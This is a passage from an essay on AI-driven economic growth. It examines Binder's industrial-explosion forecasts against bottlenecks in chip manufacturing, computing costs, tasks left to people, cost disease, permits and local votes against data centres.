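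Robots would earn less than human wages once there were billions of them, so their effect on growth is the better test. In an economy growing at 0.46 a year, keeping a robot costs the network 46% of its price each year, because the same resources could have been growing elsewhere. Wear adds 20% a year for a robot that lasts five years, bringing the total to 66%. For one that lasts two months, wear adds 600%, bringing the total to 646%, about ten times as much. Binder's earlier result for robots and computing that cost ten times as much was growth of 0.46 a year, a doubling every year and a half. So robots that wore out every two months would seriously slow growth, but the network could still grow quickly. It would need far more reducers and magnets, though, unless it reused the good ones from broken robots.

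Lee also worries about know-how that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on these jobs because automating them is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her first answer seems right if automation is gradual, because the experts will still be around to teach. Trial and error is less promising in a chip plant, where a single trial can take months.

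### Chips

In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a Samsung engineer explains that a silicon wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a small change at one step can cause defects hundreds of steps later. Engineers have to run real wafers to find out whether it does, and a plant making the most advanced chips typically needs one or two years of these test runs. The plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines the plant needs to print the finest patterns.

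If AI did all office work at ten times human speed and capable humanoids existed, the engineer expects that capacity for advanced chips would grow by 17 or 18% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 14%. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of five. Robots would add little because advanced plants already automate nearly everything except repairs. The engineer calls the growth figure a guess, and it depends heavily on the assumption that ASML and its suppliers will be slow to expand.

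In 2026 they were expanding faster than that, but still far too slowly to double every year. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. At that pace, its capacity would double in about 2.6 years. According to *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (Xinhua, 2026), ASML's chief executive expected planned supply to fall short of demand in both years and was looking for ways to add more. The company had begun building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September. Some customers already wanted to order machines for 2030, so weak demand was not limiting ASML's expansion.

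One reader of Binder's calculation expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck. Binder, commenting as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the capital a robot economy needs, and that it could compensate for long lead times by expanding the chip industry further. This is reasonable for an economy already arranged for rapid growth, but less convincing for the first few years, when the robot economy would have to rely on existing lithography machines. Binder also said he had not investigated chips in detail and that a shortage might be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables.

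How much a chip shortage would matter depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. In the appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses Joe Carlsmith's central estimate that matching a human brain would take a quadrillion operations a second. A server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that. Since people work less than a quarter of the hours in a year, one server would replace about 130 workers. Employing them at $70,000 each would cost $9.1 million a year. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, so it would pay for itself in about 17 days.

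However, Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If human-level work takes 100 times as much compute as the central estimate, the server replaces only 1.3 workers and takes nearly five years to pay for itself.

Growth would slow sharply. With free labour, the invented one-industry economy used earlier to explain the Von Neumann growth rate grew at 0.45/0.75, or 0.6 a year. Suppose servers do work that used to earn 30 cents of every dollar of output. At 100 times the computing, this takes about $1.40 of servers per dollar of yearly output, and if servers last five years, they lose 28 cents of that value to wear each year. Growth falls to (0.45 − 0.28)/(0.75 + 1.40), or about 0.08 a year, and the economy takes nearly nine years to double. Binder concedes that computing costs 1,000 times higher could be a strong drag on growth, but this rough calculation suggests that 100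 times would be enough.

Todd doubts that such high costs would last, because the cost of running AI at a given level of ability keeps falling. He assumes that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a task about threefold each year. At that rate, a hundredfold gap would close in a little over four years, so expensive computing would delay growth rather than slow it permanently. Existing chips could also run three times as many robots each year, so the number of robots could double annually without any new chips. If the efficiency gains stopped before the gap closed, the network could grow only about as fast as chipmakers added capacity.

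## Tasks left to people, and permission to build

Binder's growth rates are based on the assumption that machines can do every task production requires. If people still have to do a few of those tasks, machines may sit idle until that work is done. Economists call an essential task like this a weak link, because its slow growth holds back everything else.

If a car plant gets ten times as many welding robots but the same few inspectors have to pass every car, it won't make ten times as many cars. The inspectors might check each car less carefully, so output would rise a little. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far extra welding can make up for scarce inspection. At σ = 0, extra welding doesn't help at all, and at any value below one, output stays finite even with unlimited welding.

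For *n* equally important tasks, the usual formula for output is

*Y* = [(*X*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + … + *X*ₙ^((σ−1)/σ)) / *n*]^(σ/(σ−1))

where each *X* is the amount of one task. The arithmetic is easiest at σ = 0.5, because both exponents are then −1. Suppose people start by doing one unit of every task, so output is 1. Machines then take over 95% of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them, and the terms for those tasks shrink to zero. The workers move to the remaining 5%, so each of these tasks now has 20 times as many people and contributes 1/20 to the sum. The average over all tasks is 0.05 × 1/20, or 1/400, which makes output 400. If the workers had stayed where they were, output would have reached only 20.

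In general, if people keep a share *s* of the tasks, output can rise to at most (1/*s*)^(1/(1−σ)) times its old level:

| Share of tasks left to people | σ near 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 10 times | 25 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 72 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times |

This is only an illustration. It assumes that any worker can do any task equally well and starts from an economy in which people do every task.

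Binder uses the strictest case. He reasons that if people must still handle one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could support a 20-fold increase in production, and by then someone will probably have automated the remaining tasks. Twenty-fold growth is a little over four doublings, so this limit would hardly affect growth in the first few years.

However, "one task in 20" has to mean one in 20 of the tasks people do now. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that machines already did 81% of the tasks in American private business in 2023. If people ended up with 5% of all tasks, they would keep about a quarter of the tasks they do now, and each remaining task could have only 3.8 times as many workers. With Jones and Tonetti's values of 0.3 for σ and 58% for labour's share of income, output could rise to at most about 8.5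 times today's level. If output doubled every year, it would reach that ceiling in about three years.

### How quickly machines take over the rest

To study how much past growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti used official productivity data for American private business and agriculture since 1950, and for computers, cars, retail and software from 1987 to 2017. They set σ to 0.3, partly because most estimates of how easily equipment replaces workers are well below one.

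Official statistics don't record which tasks machines took over and when, so the estimates here come from ChatGPT, which listed 100 or more essential tasks for an industry and estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. On these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in private business, and improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

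Growth came mainly from moving tasks from people to machines, which were improving quickly. If no more tasks had moved to machines after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future, with machines helping in research as well as production. If AI continues the pattern seen in private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been at the old growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second simulation, incomes become infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks must always stay with people. Jones and Tonetti treat it as an extreme case, and it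 starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the usual American rate.

The weakest part of this is the history of automation they got from ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". Their printed instructions for the car industry include a line about the fraction of farms that have automated each task, evidently left over from the instructions for agriculture. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6-point advantage of machines in private business would fall to 0.1 points.

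An error of that size would also change the forecast. More output pays for more research, which improves machines, which then raise output again. Jones and Tonetti's rough measure of this feedback, with all rates in per cent a year, is

(0.5 + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3

The 0.5 is their guess at how fast people improve, 1.43 is 1/(1−σ), and 3 is the current growth rate of output. If the result is above one, each round of growth sets off a larger one, and growth explodes. An automation rate of 1.7% gives a result very close to one, half that rate gives less than 0.6, and the computer industry's 4% gives about two.

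Jones and Tonetti count Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek among the economists who have highlighted that bottlenecks may not prevent explosive growth if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. But the feedback between the two can't overcome a task that machines will never do. When Jones and Tonetti permanently reserve 3% of tasks for people in their model, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

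This is consistent with Binder's growth rates. Once machines do every task, output in Jones and Tonetti's equations depends only on the amount of capital and how productive it is. Binder starts from that point. Growth is slow in Jones and Tonetti's simulations because machines take decades to reach it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) likewise expects the large gains to come only after the vast majority of weak links are gone.

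In the blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor also attributes the disagreement to timing. He expects robots that can do general work around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks the weak links remaining after that will mostly be things like energy, and that σ between human and machine tasks will stop mattering.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that Jones and Tonetti leave out much of what is new about AI. In their equations, a new idea makes machines better at every task alike, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was slowing them down. In the equations, AI also can't speed up AI research in particular or make scientists more productive than in past decades. Coey would add digital workers, which companies can get more of by investing in AI, and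 would let better machines help people with the tasks they keep.

Economists can answer some of this by pointing out that companies have always had good reason to automate their most expensive tasks, so the slow historical rate already reflects those efforts. They can also reply that digital workers help only if they can do the tasks that remain, many of which may be physical. The argument about better tools is harder to dismiss, because if an AI headset let electricians work three times as fast, and everyone else doing the remaining tasks sped up equally, the ceiling on output would triple. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

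### Expensive care and unlimited steel

Jones and Tonetti think people may keep some tasks for decades, such as looking after a confused dementia patient at night and rewiring a renovated building. A shortage of electricians could hold up a steel mill that supplies robot factories, but a shortage of night nurses couldn't, however much families had to pay for a nurse.

The rising price of nursing is an example of Baumol's cost disease. When factories become more productive, wages rise across the economy, including for work that still takes as many hours as before. That work becomes more expensive and takes a growing share of spending.

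Cost disease can make measured growth very slow while physical production grows rapidly. Suppose people spend half their money on factory goods and half on care, and the elasticity of substitution between the two (σ) is 0.5. Factory output doubles every year, while the amount of care stays the same. After four years, factories produce 16 times as much, but their goods have become so cheap that they take only 6% of spending. GDP growth weights each industry by its share of spending, so it has fallen from 0.35 to 0.04 a year even though factory output is still doubling annually. Over the four years, GDP has not quite doubled.

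Something similar has already happened with computers. A chip holds 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s, but according to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* contrasts the 40% yearly growth implied by Moore's law with the roughly 2% yearly growth in American income per person over the past 150 years.

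Binder accepts that human services will become expensive, so he counts physical output instead of GDP. That is the right choice for predicting how many houses or drones an economy can build. A forecast of slow GDP growth therefore doesn't refute him unless the slow tasks are ones that steel mills and robot factories need.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, makes this distinction precise. He calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or its value, does too. Energy, logistics and maintenance are his likely examples. Work is supplementary if output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds, as may be true of crafts, hospitality and design. He proves that if AI can in principle do everything, and computing power keeps growing, the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. People may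 keep some supplementary work without slowing growth. His result describes the long run and gives no date. He also lists judges' work as possibly supplementary, which seems doubtful wherever a court must decide whether a mine can open.

### A group of industries growing alone

According to Windows on Theory, if AI fully automates a share *x* of the economy, GDP can rise to at most 1/(1−*x*) times its old level. Automating all desk work, about 30% of GDP, would then raise GDP by at most roughly 42%. This is the σ = 0.5 case again, with nobody moving to the remaining tasks.

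The limit applies only if every part of the economy has to grow in step. Some supporters of the industrial explosion reply that it doesn't, since ten times as many excavators don't require ten times as many lawsuits or haircuts. If mines, smelters, power plants, machine shops and robot factories could supply one another, they could grow as a group while the rest of the economy changed little. Engineers could also design out some tasks that still need human hands. For example, people have to thread floppy cables through a car, but a robot can bolt in a rigid metal bar that carries the same current.

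Critics can answer that such a group would have to be enormous. Almost every industry uses steel, concrete and copper wire, or buys from one that does. The makers of those materials also need chemicals, bearings, vehicles and instruments. To grow independently, the group would have to make nearly all of these at tolerable cost. It would be smaller than today's economy because it could do without hospitals and cosmetics, but it would probably resemble the industry of a large country more than a cluster of factories in a desert.

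The group could buy what it couldn't make for a while. Suppose it starts as 1% of the economy, doubles every year and buys goods from outside worth a twentieth of its output. After six years it needs only about 3% of what everyone else produces. But if all its purchases are of a single component that makes up 0.5% of the outside economy's output, it needs the entire supply after just over three years. Advanced chips could well be such a component. The group would then have to wait for outside suppliers to expand or learn to make the component itself, so its early growth is weak evidence that it can keep doubling.

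### Permits, safety rules and local votes

Governments can create weak links by law. A machine may be able to inspect a factory well, but if the law requires a human official's signature, the factory can't open until an official signs.

Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, argues that explosive growth, which some economists define as 30% a year, would require businesses to adopt AI without friction and data centres to get permits without delay. These conditions are too strict for physical output. With the growth rate of 0.79 for an automated economy running close to round the clock, the earlier formula for waiting times implies that output would still grow by slightly more than 30% a year if every new machine had to stand idle for four years before officials let it start. If companies could apply before building, the wait would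 slow growth even less.

A limit on the number of permits would slow growth far more than a long wait for each one. If officials can approve only 100 plants a year, an economy with 100 plants can double in a year, but one with 1,000 needs ten years. However good the robots are, growth stops being exponential until the agencies hire more people or let AI do the reviews.

Safety rules could have a similar effect. If a law required one human supervisor for every 20 robots, and all of America's roughly 160 million workers became supervisors, the country could run at most 3.2 billion robots. If it began with 20 million robots, it would need more than seven doublings to reach that limit.

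Rinehart's better evidence is how slowly people have adopted earlier technologies. Electricity took about 50 years to replace steam, and farmers in the Corn Belt adopted tractors about 20 years after those in the Wheat Belt. Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like skilled labourers arriving than like a new kind of machine, and that generative AI has already spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. This is convincing for software, but robots that need new factories, power lines and insurance seem likely to spread slowly, as tractors did.

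People can also refuse to have the buildings near them. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states and backed restrictions or bans in all but one (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them outright. The only place where voters did not back a restriction or ban was Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. An organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocked on a door.

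Places where residents are angry enough to force a vote are not a random sample. But Trapnell also cites an October poll in which 71% of people in Ohio, which already has more than 200 data centres, favoured a temporary ban on new ones. A fully automated factory might be no more popular, since it would use a lot of land and electricity and employ almost nobody once people had built it.

### Would permissive places outgrow strict ones?

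Binder expects regulation to slow the robots but thinks stopping them would be very hard. If one American state bans them, another gets the factories and the profits. If the United States gives them up and China doesn't, China soon has a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing robots and AI. Those countries would always be tempted, and Binder thinks at least one would give in.

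His argument is strongest for American states, which can't put tariffs on one another's goods. A ban in Ohio mostly moves the factory to another state, with a delay of a few months and perhaps a worse site. The argument requires some states to stay permissive. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, but Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the state's new senator-elect wants to end the exemption, and that its governor-elect had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

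Between countries, Binder's reply depends on trade. A small permissive country would not have all the industries needed to build robots, so it would have to import chips, machine tools and probably ore. Strict countries could refuse to sell them, and would have time to do so. A country that produced 1% of the world's output and doubled its output every year would take six to seven years to match all other countries combined, even if none of them grew. A permissive China would be much harder to hold back, because it already makes most of what it would need.

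Binder recognises that a treaty would have to control imports, but he doesn't consider how easily governments could check each other's compliance. Mines, power plants and factories are large enough to show up in satellite images, so an industrial explosion would be much harder to hide than a laboratory. Inspectors would also have several doublings in which to notice it. Keeping a treaty in force is probably harder than checking compliance. A treaty that collapsed after ten years would have delayed growth by ten years, and better AI might make the growth that followed even faster.

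Binder also assumes that whoever runs a country will want the extra production, though elsewhere in his essay he gives a reason why some might not. Full automation would free rulers from depending on their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, much as oil revenue already does in some countries. A ruler might welcome that, but whoever controlled the robots could also overthrow him, so he might allow only as many robots as he could keep in loyal hands. Under an elected government, voters would expect to lose both their jobs and their influence, and could vote against the factories while there were still few of them. A threatening neighbour with a growing robot army would give either kind of government a strong reason to build anyway.
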